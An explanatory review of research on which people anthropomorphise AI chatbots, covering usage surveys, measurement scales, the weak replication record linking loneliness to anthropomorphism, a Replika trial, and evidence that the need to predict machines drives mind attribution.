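# Which users anthropomorphise AI most, and what telling them it is not a person achieves

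## What does it mean to anthropomorphise an AI, and how is it measured?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human, especially a mind with thoughts, intentions or feelings. People anthropomorphise pets, storms, gods and cars. They also did it to computer programs long before those programs could converse well. Users often anthropomorphised ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a therapist by asking questions. Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in the first person, and their makers have commercial reasons to make them seem human. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), a review for physicians, reports that consumers routinely anthropomorphise chatbots and attributes this largely to design.

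Some people use a chatbot as a search box, others as a friend, and a few become attached to one in ways that harm them. Lawmakers have responded partly with disclosure rules, which require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Whether telling them can help depends on what they already believe and feel, and "anthropomorphism" often covers several beliefs and feelings at once.

### How many people turn to chatbots for company

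Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% of adults use a chatbot to look up information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly one user in five has gone to one for emotional support or advice. The survey asked whether people had ever done so, so it counts someone who did it once the same as someone who does it daily.

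Younger adults are much more likely to get emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 do so, compared with 13% of those aged 30–49, 4% of those aged 50–64 and 2% of those aged 65 and over. The share who use chatbots for companionship falls from 7% to 1% across the same age groups. Part of the gap exists because about three quarters of people over 65 never use chatbots. But even among chatbot users, only about one in twelve in the oldest group get emotional support from them, compared with at least one in five in the youngest.

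*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reported a separate Pew study in which 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The research institute RAND asked adolescents and young adults whether they seek a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share who said they do rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in RAND's November survey, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

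Higher figures exist. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Differences of wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap with Pew. (The commission's own figure for US adults, 14%, looks like Pew's 10% and 4% added together, which would count anyone who gave both answers twice.)

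A companion chatbot is one that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship, so a general assistant counts as one when somebody uses it that way. JCOTS found no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots used for company. None of these surveys measured how attached people were. When Pew asked whether chatbots helped or hurt people's happiness and relationships, the most common answer was neither.

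### Politeness, disposition, belief and attachment

Someone who thanks a chatbot may or may not think it has a mind. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued from a long series of experiments that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", like their dealings with each other. Researchers call this idea Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), participants returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a computer on their own team, even though they denied that a computer deserved such treatment.

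It is uncertain how far those results apply to chatbots. As Fabes and colleagues point out, the original experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A modern chatbot may remember months of conversation. The effect may also fade as a technology becomes familiar. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) argues that it no longer holds for the kind of machine used in the early CASA research.

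Trait anthropomorphism is a person's general tendency to see humanlike qualities in animals, nature and machines. Mind attribution is how much mind a person ascribes to one particular system. Researchers usually split it into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Attachment is an emotional bond with the system, which shows when a user misses it or becomes distressed at losing it. It becomes over-attachment when it brings dependence, distress or the loss of human contact or daily functioning.

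Ruth, a hypothetical retired bookkeeper, has talked to a chatbot every evening since her husband died. She thanks it and softens her complaints, so an observer would record plenty of social behaviour. On a questionnaire about whether mountains, cars and insects have minds, she answers "not at all" to every question, so her trait anthropomorphism score is close to zero. When a researcher asks about the chatbot itself, she says it plans its answers rather well but feels nothing, which counts as middling agency and no experience. When the company retires the version she is used to, she misses it and sleeps badly for a week. Ruth is attached to the chatbot, but she never believed it was human or had feelings, so a notice that she is talking to an AI would tell her nothing new. Whether she is over-attached depends on further facts, such as whether she has stopped answering her sister's calls.

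We can also easily imagine her opposite, a man who is quite sure that trees and oceans have minds but uses a chatbot only twice a year, for his tax return.

### The three-factor theory

Much of the research on why some people anthropomorphise more than others starts from a theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human* (2007). They proposed one cognitive cause and two motives to explain when people anthropomorphise.

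The cognitive cause, which they call elicited agent knowledge, is the knowledge about humans that everyone has readily available. People know what it is like to be a person, but they know far less about what goes on in a beetle or a server. When something behaves in a way that seems to fit their knowledge of humans, that knowledge comes to mind first, and they reason from it unless they have rival knowledge to correct it. Few objects fit it as well as a chatbot, which answers in sentences. On this theory, nearly everyone should anthropomorphise a chatbot to some degree. The tendency should be stronger in people with little rival knowledge, such as children, or adults who don't know how a language model produces text. It should also grow with what might be called relationship-seeking behaviour, in which the chatbot invites a bond by simulating emotion, claiming lived experience or sharing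 personal confidences.

Effectance motivation is the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing a mind to something is a convenient way to explain its puzzling behaviour. For example, a user who decides that a chatbot "took offence" can explain why it refused a request and has an idea of what to try next. The theory therefore predicts that people with a strong need for certainty or control will anthropomorphise more, and that anyone will do so more when a machine behaves erratically.

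The third factor, sociality motivation, is the wish for social connection. People who lack human company should be more likely than people who have enough to find a humanlike companion in something else. This prediction makes loneliness an obvious explanation when someone forms a bond with a chatbot. Epley and colleagues gathered their evidence by manipulating each factor and looking for the effect, as Dacey and Coane recount in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* (2023).

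The theory does not specify how much weight each factor carries, so it cannot predict whether a lonely software engineer will anthropomorphise a chatbot, because loneliness makes this more likely and technical knowledge makes it less likely. It also covers only anthropomorphism, which is different from attachment. The wish for company could plausibly drive both. If so, lonely users would tend to see more mind in a chatbot and also grow fonder of it, without one causing the other, and correcting their belief about its mind would not change their fondness.

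### Questionnaires and scales

The best-known measure of the trait is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). Respondents answer fifteen questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"), for a total score between 0 and 150. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of scales for research on human–robot interaction, lists all the questions in *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). Five concern animals, such as "To what extent do cows have intentions?" The other ten concern nature and technology, such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" and "To what extent does a car have free will?"

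Fifteen further questions act as a control. They concern qualities that need no mind, such as how durable a forest is or how good-looking the average robot is. Their purpose is to catch people who simply give high ratings to everything. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, a brain-imaging study that used both sets, reports a reliability of 0.80 for the anthropomorphic questions and 0.58 for the controls. (The statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 as answers to the different questions rise and fall together.)

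The trait is reasonably stable over time. Dacey and Coane note that people who score high on the questionnaire condemn the destruction of machines and plants more harshly and report more trust in machines. The scale was fairly well constructed, and reviewers for the HRI Scale Database judged that it met nine of their thirteen criteria. The missing items included a full list of the questions first tried and the statistics showing how well each question fits its group.

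For research on chatbots, the questionnaire's content is a bigger worry than its statistics. Only five of the fifteen questions are about technology, and they cover cars, televisions, computers, robots and devices in general. A respondent who gives the maximum score to the fish, the cow, the cheetah, the insect and the reptile gets 50 points without attributing any human traits to a machine. Those points wouldn't be a sign of error, since animals do have minds of some sort. The total score is therefore a poor guide to what somebody thinks of ChatGPT, and studies that report only the total may understate any link.

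Critics also object that the IDAQ's questions demand abstract reflection, since few people have a settled view on whether mountains have free will. The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire is an alternative that is closer to everyday habits. One of its items, as described in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, is about feeling that one's printer or phone is being deliberately awkward. Another is about having put stray toys with the others as a child so that they would not be lonely. The two questionnaires correlated strongly among UK residents in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, so the IDAQ's philosophical wording has probably not completely distorted its results.

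To measure mind attribution, researchers need to ask people about the system itself. A common choice is a ten-item scale that Kozak, Marsh and Wegner published in 2006. The *Methodological Details Appendix* to an experiment on a "smart" exercise mirror quotes one item for each dimension: "It is capable of doing things on purpose" for agency and "It has complex feelings" for experience.

Other researchers use separate scales for different aspects of anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, recruited 70 users of the companion chatbot Replika through a Reddit forum, along with 120 people who did not use it. Participants rated the chatbot's experience, consciousness, agency and human-likeness on seven-point scales. Users who gave higher ratings also reported more benefit to their social lives. Perceived human-likeness accounted for 26% of the variation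 in reported benefit, consciousness for 18%, experience for 17% and agency for 9%. A model combining all four still accounted for 26%, and leaving out consciousness or experience did not weaken it. The four scales therefore overlap heavily, and respondents may find it easier to rate human-likeness than qualities they cannot observe.

The sample consisted of enthusiasts judging their own relationships, so it is weak evidence that seeing a mind in Replika benefits anyone. It does show why dependence should be asked about separately, since the same users were fairly comfortable with the chatbot developing emotions (an average of 5.46 out of 7) but lukewarm about becoming dependent on it (3.91).

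### What self-report misses

All these instruments record what people are willing to say on reflection. The CASA experiments suggest that such answers are incomplete, because participants behaved socially towards computers while denying any reason to. Dacey and Coane therefore distinguish explicit anthropomorphism, which a questionnaire can capture, from an implicit kind that is automatic. A user might sincerely rate a chatbot 1 out of 7 for feelings and still hesitate to close the window mid-conversation.

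Implicit anthropomorphism is hard to measure. In one experiment that Dacey and Coane describe, people played a game with a robot called Robovie. They then saw a picture of Robovie or another robot and had to decide quickly whether a silhouette showed a human or an object. The picture of Robovie had the predicted effect on decisions about human silhouettes. But the experimenters failed to shift people's automatic responses and stated opinions independently of each other, and they had no validated implicit measure to check theirs against.

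Dacey and Coane used animals instead. Participants saw an animal that appeared happy or sad, then sorted a word as positive or negative. They made more errors when the word clashed with the animal's apparent mood, though they were no slower, and the effect seemed more robust in older adults. This supports the idea that people read emotion in nonhuman faces partly automatically. Text chatbots have no face, however, so an implicit response to them remains plausible but poorly measured.

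### Three statements a disclosure can make

An identity disclosure is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI and not a human. A periodic reminder is an identity disclosure repeated during use, for example every three hours. An intent disclosure is a statement of what the operator has set the system up to achieve with the user, such as keeping them subscribed.

People who argue about disclosure often conflate three messages. The first two, "this is an AI" and "this is not a human", are factual, and a company can state both without taking a position on machine minds. The third, "this has no feelings and is not a person", denies that the system has experiences. It also denies that the system has personhood, which depends on moral and legal views as well as on facts about the machine.

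Guingrich and Graziano call whether an AI is or could be conscious "a contentious question", but official documents often treat it as settled. JCOTS, for instance, defines emulated empathy as the imitation of empathy by a model "lacking actual human understanding or experience". This is accurate if it denies only *human* experience, which no software has, but if it denies any experience at all, it is a philosophical position that a user may reject while understanding how chatbots work.

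The three messages are also relevant to different measurements. Someone can believe without contradiction that a chatbot is an AI and that it has complex feelings. Only the third message disputes the belief that it has feelings, which is the kind of belief the mind attribution scales measure. None of the three addresses attachment directly, as Ruth's case illustrates. An experiment on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how another would work.

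## Are lonely people more likely to anthropomorphise AI?

If the three-factor theory is right about sociality motivation, lonely people should see more of a mind in a chatbot than other people do. Researchers often treat this as established. For instance, *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* cites experiments in which both chronic and induced loneliness led people to humanise pets and devices.

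The evidence that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise AI is weaker than citations of it suggest. Only one of the original studies concerned machines, and it had very few participants. A large replication found little sign of the correlation. In a three-week trial with a companion chatbot, loneliness did not predict how human the chatbot seemed to people, but their desire for company, which was measured separately, did.

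### Three studies from 2008

The claim that lonely people anthropomorphise more goes back to *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), in which Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo reported three studies. In Study 1, people answered three questions about loneliness and rated a set of gadgets. Lonelier participants saw more humanlike qualities in the gadgets. The study had 20 participants, according to John Protzko's review published alongside Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*

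Studies 2 and 3 were experiments. In Study 2, the experimenters told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, with few close relationships. Those participants then expressed stronger belief in supernatural beings such as God.

Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* describes Study 3, in which one group watched a clip from *Cast Away*, where Tom Hanks is stranded on an island. A second group watched the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs*, and a third the sports comedy *Major League*. All three groups then chose three traits to describe a pet, from a list that mixed sociable, humanlike traits such as "thoughtful" with plainer ones such as "energetic". The *Cast Away* group tended to choose the humanlike traits. The thriller was included to test whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect, and fear did not.

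The two experiments could show whether loneliness causes anthropomorphism, but they measured beliefs about gods and pets. Only Study 1 involved machines, and it was a correlational study of 20 people. Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) write in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that people who expected to end up alone "ascribed more mind to AI agents", although Study 2 measured belief in supernatural beings.

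### The replications

In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci repeated the gadget study with 178 people. Lonelier participants again saw more humanlike qualities in gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand so its owner has to get up and chase it.

They also ran an experiment, which Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes. Before rating the gadgets, some participants thought about a person they trusted, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being together and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Those who had thought about someone close anthropomorphised the gadgets less. This is the best evidence that the need for company affects how people see machines, but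 without a neutral group, we can't tell whether thinking of a loved one lowered the ratings or thinking of an acquaintance raised them.

In the same study, attachment anxiety, which combines an intense desire for closeness with a fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. Attachment avoidance, the habit of keeping other people at a distance, did not predict it.

Other attempts to repeat the findings were less successful. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported repeats of 100 psychology studies, including a loneliness experiment from the 2008 series. That repeat had 78 participants, and a reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports later pointed out that it did not provide enough evidence that making people feel disconnected strengthens belief in supernatural beings.

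The largest test is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection so that the researchers could not adjust their hypotheses or analyses to suit the results. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, recruited 885 Americans online. They correlated loneliness with ratings of the original gadgets, ratings of pets, and belief in supernatural beings, and found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the 2008 result. (Their clearest finding about gadgets was that people anthropomorphised the less controllable ones more, which concerns effectance motivation.) Chambers (2024), in the editor's published verdict, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the result a non-replication. Xiao and colleagues tested only the correlation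 and did not try to make anyone feel lonely, so their result does not directly contradict Studies 2 and 3.

### Was it a fair test?

The replication team raised some doubts of their own in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. One concerned floor responses, which are answers bunched at the bottom of a scale. If nine people in ten say that an alarm clock has no free will, lonely people and everyone else will give nearly identical answers, and any correlation with loneliness will be hard to detect. Protzko considered the low scores the biggest worry about the study. Nobody can check whether people gave higher ratings in 2008, because the original article did not report average ratings for the gadgets.

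The different measures of anthropomorphism also correlated poorly with one another. If they all measured a single tendency, someone who humanises a pet should be more likely than average to humanise a gadget and to believe in spirits. Because the correlations are so weak, a link between loneliness and any one measure is hard to interpret. The same problem affects the 2008 series, in which results about gadgets, gods and dogs were all counted as support for one hypothesis.

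Xiao and colleagues also used the gadgets from 2008, when a rolling alarm clock may have seemed more remarkable. Protzko called the choice of materials a trap. If replicators find no effect, critics can say that the materials were out of date if they kept the old ones, or that the study was no longer a replication if they updated them. The team replied that both complaints can be legitimate but are easy to make once the results are known, and proposed comparing many studies to see whether the choice of materials matters.

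That seems right as a rule for judging replications, but the complaint does little to support the original claim when the question is about AI. If the rolling clock is too dated to test the theory now, its 2008 ratings are a poor guide to how lonely people see a chatbot, and the theory should be tested on chatbots instead.

### How 20 people can produce a large correlation

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things do not rise and fall together. Suppose the true correlation between loneliness and humanising gadgets is 0.10. Loneliness would then account for 1% of the differences in how much people humanise gadgets. A researcher who tests 20 people will rarely get 0.10, because a couple of unusual participants can swing the result. In 95% of such studies, the correlation would be between about −0.36 and 0.52.

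Researchers usually call a result significant if, when there is really no relation, chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, roughly 6% of studies will find a significant correlation in the expected direction, and all of them will overestimate it more than fourfold. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mainly see these overestimates, even if no researcher cheats.

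With 885 people, a correlation only has to reach about 0.07 to be statistically significant, and 95% of studies would measure a correlation between roughly 0.03 and 0.17. About 85% would detect the correlation, and none would be likely to exaggerate it much. A large study that finds a weak correlation should therefore count for more than a small study that finds a strong one. The pattern is common in psychology, and when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies, it found effects half as large as the originals on average.

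The study by Bartz and colleagues, with 178 people, falls in between. At that size a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would also tend to exaggerate any weak correlation it found. A true correlation somewhat below 0.10 could be consistent with both their positive result and the weak one from 885 people. Positive results still appear, as in *College students' loneliness and mobile phone addiction*, where lonelier students were more likely to personify their phones. But a correlation this weak, if it exists, would barely help predict whether a particular lonely person will anthropomorphise AI.

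### Robots give conflicting answers

In studies of robots, which are closer to chatbots than alarm clocks are, researchers have tried to induce loneliness as well as measure it. *Germ-Free Robotic Friends* (2022) describes an experiment by Eyssel and Reich, published in 2013, in which people who recalled a time of loneliness or exclusion attributed more mental capacities to a humanoid robot than people who recalled something neutral.

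*Germ-Free Robotic Friends* was written by psychologists at Bielefeld University, who then ran a similar experiment of their own. They asked 138 people to write about a time when others excluded them, a pleasant time with someone close, or what they had done the day before. Participants then saw a picture of NAO, a humanoid robot, and imagined talking to it. What they had written about made no difference to how much agency or experience they attributed to the robot.

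The experiment took place in April and May 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The psychologists also asked participants how lonely they were and how lonely they had been before the pandemic. Those whose loneliness had risen more saw more agency in the robot and looked forward more to talking to it. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experimental effect, and it relies on people's memory of how lonely they used to be, but it suggests that a recent loss of company may matter more than long-term loneliness.

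Three experiments in China by Jianning Dang and Li Liu suggest the opposite, as Hedrih (2023) reports in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*. In the first, 299 adults thought about times when they had felt connected to others, times when they had felt disconnected, or neither. They then watched a video of a man knocking over a robot and rated how far the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. People who recalled feeling connected gave the robot the highest ratings, while those who recalled feeling disconnected did not differ from the control group. The result held when Dang and Liu controlled for positive feelings, so a good mood did not explain it.

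Dang and Liu's explanation is that feeling close to others makes people more interested in social contact generally, including with robots. In a second study, with 200 people, those who felt connected reported more interest in interacting with robots, and those with more interest anthropomorphised robots more. In the third study, they manipulated this interest by getting people to agree or disagree with leading statements and then giving them fake feedback about how interested they were. Raising people's interest made them rate two robots as more human. However, none of these participants met a real robot.

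This is hard to reconcile with Bartz and colleagues, who found that thinking of a close relationship *reduced* anthropomorphism. The two teams used different objects, comparison groups and populations, any of which might explain the conflict. In *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023), the effect of loneliness depended on what the robot looked like, so the choice of robot may matter too. And when the Bielefeld psychologists had people recall a pleasant time with someone close, much as both teams did, it had no effect. I'd put little weight on any one of these experiments, and together they don't consistently support the idea that a *lack* of company makes people humanise machines. Dang and Liu's results fit better with the idea that wanting contact is what matters, since people with good relationships can want it too.

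### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano tested both ideas with an actual chatbot. They recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

On average, chatbot users and word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, support and belonging), or in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported more desire for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey were still using the chatbot, while 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered were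 still playing.

These null results come from groups of fewer than 80 people, which can easily be too small to detect small effects. The participants were also paid to spend a few minutes a day with a chatbot they had not chosen, so they may not resemble people who seek out Replika and talk to it for hours.

Guingrich and Graziano also looked at differences between people within the chatbot group. Before participants knew which task they would get, the researchers measured their loneliness with a standard 20-item scale. They also measured what they call the desire to socially connect, using three statements about wanting company, support and someone to talk to "right now". They had predicted that each would be related to anthropomorphism, which they measured by averaging ratings of the same four qualities as in their earlier survey of Replika users.

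Loneliness was almost uncorrelated with anthropomorphism (0.03), but the desire to connect had a correlation of 0.40. Among word-game players, who rated the games on the same questions, neither measure predicted their ratings.

This comparison avoids the worst problems of the gadget studies. Replika is more recent than the gadgets of 2008, and floor responses can't explain the missing link with loneliness, because the same anthropomorphism scores varied enough to correlate with the desire to connect. The sample is still small, though. With 78 people, a measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true one from about −0.2 to 0.25, so the trial can't exclude a weak link with loneliness, which the gadget studies also leave open. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.03 for loneliness and 0.40 for the desire to connect.

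### From wanting company to reported effects

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants how harmful or helpful their daily task had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Those who saw Replika as more human reported larger, mostly helpful effects.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing is linked to another through a third. They proposed that wanting company is linked to seeing the chatbot as humanlike, which is in turn linked to feeling that it has affected one's relationships. The first link had an estimated strength of 0.54 and the second 0.30. Their product, 0.16, is a little over half of the total association between wanting company and the reported effects (0.29). In the word-game group, the analysis found no evidence of the first link.

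Mediation analysis assumes the order of the chain and cannot prove it, so this result does not establish a mechanism, although Guingrich and Graziano call it a "key mechanism". The trial randomised who got the chatbot but not who wanted company or who saw a mind in Replika, so its findings about those two factors are correlational, as in an ordinary survey.

The second link is the weakest. Participants rated the chatbot's human qualities and its effect on their relationships in the same surveys, so the effect could go in the other direction. Someone who found three weeks of conversation with Replika helpful might well come to see it as more alive for that reason. A third factor could also explain both ratings. People with a favourable attitude towards AI anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and they may also be more willing to say it improved their lives.

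The word-game group is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Among those participants, the second link was 0.31, almost the same as for the chatbot. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to a crossword also said it had affected their social lives more. I doubt that seeing the crossword as humanlike had much to do with the effect they reported. Some people may simply give higher ratings to whatever a researcher asks about.

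People who anthropomorphised Replika more did not score significantly higher or lower on the separate measure of social health, a questionnaire about their relationships, even though they believed the chatbot had helped those relationships.

A better test would randomly assign people to a more or less humanlike version of the same chatbot and then follow their relationships with other people. Dang and Liu's third study was a step in this direction, because they changed people's interest in robots and measured the effect on anthropomorphism. The Replika trial did not vary how human the chatbot seemed.

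### Loneliness and wanting company are different predictors

The loneliness scale measures the state of a person's social life, with statements such as "I lack companionship" and "My social relationships are superficial". The other scale measures whether the person wants company now. Ruth, the widowed bookkeeper, might agree with every statement on the first and still answer "not at all" on the second, perhaps because she has given up on company or prefers quiet evenings.

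There is good reason to expect long-term and recent loneliness to have different effects. People who have been lonely for years often distrust others and withdraw from them, whereas people who have recently lost company tend to look for more. A loneliness score doesn't distinguish between these groups. If some lonely people reach out to a chatbot and others avoid it, the average correlation could be close to zero even though the need for company matters a great deal to some of them. The lockdown result fits this account because it concerned loneliness that had recently increased. The finding about attachment anxiety also fits, since anxiously attached people actively seek closeness.

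A sceptic could object that researchers rescued a failing theory by replacing loneliness as the measure of sociality motivation when it stopped working. This objection has some force against Guingrich and Graziano's suggestion that earlier experiments succeeded because they had induced a desire to connect. That might be true of the *Cast Away* clip, but it does not explain Study 1, which used a loneliness questionnaire. The objection is less fair to their own trial, because they registered predictions about both loneliness and the desire to connect before they had the results, and only the prediction about the desire to connect held up.

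The desire to connect is a newer predictor with little evidence behind it so far. The scale has three items, the researchers wrote it themselves, and the correlation of 0.40 comes from 78 people. By the same reasoning that applies to the 2008 study, the correlation may well shrink in a larger trial. When Guingrich and Graziano searched through 29 possible predictors, both of their statistical models kept the desire to connect, but in the more cautious model it had much less weight than a favourable personal attitude towards AI.

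Even so, researchers should measure loneliness and the desire for company separately, because measuring only loneliness doesn't show whether participants wanted company. A firm or regulator that assumed lonely users were the ones who see a mind in a chatbot would often identify the wrong people. Loneliness could still matter for who becomes dependent on a chatbot.

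## Does the need to understand and control a machine make people see a mind in it?

The other motive in the three-factor theory is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. It has stronger support than loneliness. In several experiments, people saw more of a mind in gadgets and robots when they had more need to predict or control them. There is much less evidence on chatbots, and in the best recent experiment, teaching people how a language model works did not make them see less of a mind in it.

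### Why a mind is a convenient explanation

Suppose a chatbot has written out a recipe perfectly every evening this week, and tonight it leaves out the oven temperature. The cook wants to know why and whether it will happen again, but she can't see any cause. She knows that people leave things out when they are tired or careless, so she decides the chatbot is being lazy. This gives her an explanation and a plan, which is to tell it to try harder.

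Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests three ways in which seeing a mind in something might satisfy the wish to understand it. First, attributing intentions can connect scattered events into a pattern. In a 1944 experiment, for example, all but one of the participants described a film of moving shapes as a human drama. Second, knowing what someone wants helps us predict what they will do. Third, people generally reason about unfamiliar things from familiar ones, and being human is what they know best.

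The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting an object's behaviour that he called the intentional stance. A person treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. This can be sensible even if the object has no beliefs.

If this account is right, people should see more of a mind in a machine when its behaviour is harder to predict and when they have more reason to predict it. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics*, an article on service robots, names the same two triggers.

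### Unpredictable gadgets and paid predictions

The main tests are in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), by Waytz and five colleagues, which Waytz's chapter summarises. In the first study, people who reported more malfunctions in their computers also attributed more of a mind to them. This is only a correlation, and someone who thinks a computer is malicious may remember more of its failures.

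In three further studies, participants evaluated gadgets or robots, some predictable and some unpredictable. In all three, they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain scans also showed that evaluating the unpredictable ones produced more activity in regions people use to think about minds.

Those three results could also have arisen because something that moves unpredictably looks more alive, whether or not the observer wants to predict it. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes this explanation, in which unpredictable behaviour makes a robot seem autonomous, and its apparent autonomy then suggests other human characteristics.

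The fifth study helps to separate the two explanations. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the experimenters paid a random subset of them to predict what it would do. The paid participants anthropomorphised the robot more. Only the payment varied, so differences in the robot's behaviour can't explain the result. Payment may also have made people watch more closely and notice more humanlike details, but the study is still the most direct evidence that motivation matters.

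Waytz and colleagues also tested whether anthropomorphising satisfies the need to understand and control. Participants watched films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of the four in human terms and the other two objectively, and felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better. Waytz and colleagues leave open whether participants could actually predict them better.

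Other researchers have found similar effects. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, people who controlled an electromagnet that moved marbles rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people without control of the magnet did so significantly more often. Morewedge found that people playing games for money against an unknown opponent were more likely to think it was an intentional agent, and not a mindless computer, when they lost or got an unfair share. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, cites five papers in which anticipating or explaining a robot's behaviour led people to attribute more of a mind to it.

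The evidence for effectance, the need to understand and control, is better than the evidence for loneliness, since several teams manipulated effectance directly and got results in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain. Waytz's chapter does not give sample sizes or effect sizes. Waytz and Epley also worked on the 2008 loneliness studies, which found a correlation between loneliness and gadget ratings that largely disappeared in a bigger sample.

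### Controllable gadgets in the large replication

The bigger sample offers some independent support. Xiao and colleagues added a question to the 2008 design about how controllable each gadget was. People anthropomorphised gadgets less when they saw them as more controllable.

The correlation with controllability is more impressive given the low scores that worried the study's reviewer. The ratings still varied enough to show that correlation, so low scores alone are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a link with loneliness.

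Even so, a correlation between two sets of ratings is weaker evidence than an experiment. The influence could go the other way, because a gadget that seems to have a will of its own will also seem harder to control. Or a third feature could affect both ratings. The rolling alarm clock, for example, is hard to control, and it also moves rather like a small animal. Randomly assigning which participants get control, as with the magnet, can rule out both possibilities.

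Anthropomorphism may also change how controllable a thing seems, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out. People humanise what they can't predict, and humanising it then makes it seem more predictable. In a survey, the second effect would partly cancel the first, so the correlation between unpredictability and anthropomorphism could understate how much unpredictability leads people to humanise things.

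### Desire for control, need for closure and need for cognition

If effectance motivation drives anthropomorphism, people who have more of it should anthropomorphise more. One early study supports this. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their desire for control and watched a video of two dogs, one of which moved less predictably than the other. They humanised the less predictable dog more, and those with a strong desire for control humanised both dogs more than other participants did. But dogs have minds, so it is easier to see a mind in a dog than in a machine.

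Researchers studying how people judge robots have looked at two related traits. Need for closure is the desire for definite answers, order and predictability. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Someone with a high need for closure might quickly decide that a robot has a mind because that explains its behaviour. The effect of need for cognition is less obvious, because people who enjoy thinking might try harder to explain the robot's behaviour but also be more willing to question their first explanation.

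*The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which presents a questionnaire on how far people explain robots' behaviour in mental terms, found that people with a higher need for cognition or need for closure tended to give more mental explanations. The correlations were modest, between 0.17 and 0.26. Both traits correlated more strongly with ratings of robots' agency, at 0.45 for need for cognition and 0.30 to 0.36 for the different parts of need for closure.

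Those higher figures may be misleading. The researchers also measured aversion to thinking, and its correlation with agency was only −0.06. That correlation should be more strongly negative if people who enjoy thinking see much more agency in robots. One explanation is that some participants agreed with whatever statement they read, which would create positive correlations between otherwise unrelated questions.

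Other research contradicts the result for need for cognition. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) cites work in which people with a higher need for cognition saw less of a mind in machines. It also cites evidence that people tend to see minds in machines by default, especially when their attention is overloaded. That fits the idea that careful thought corrects a first impression.

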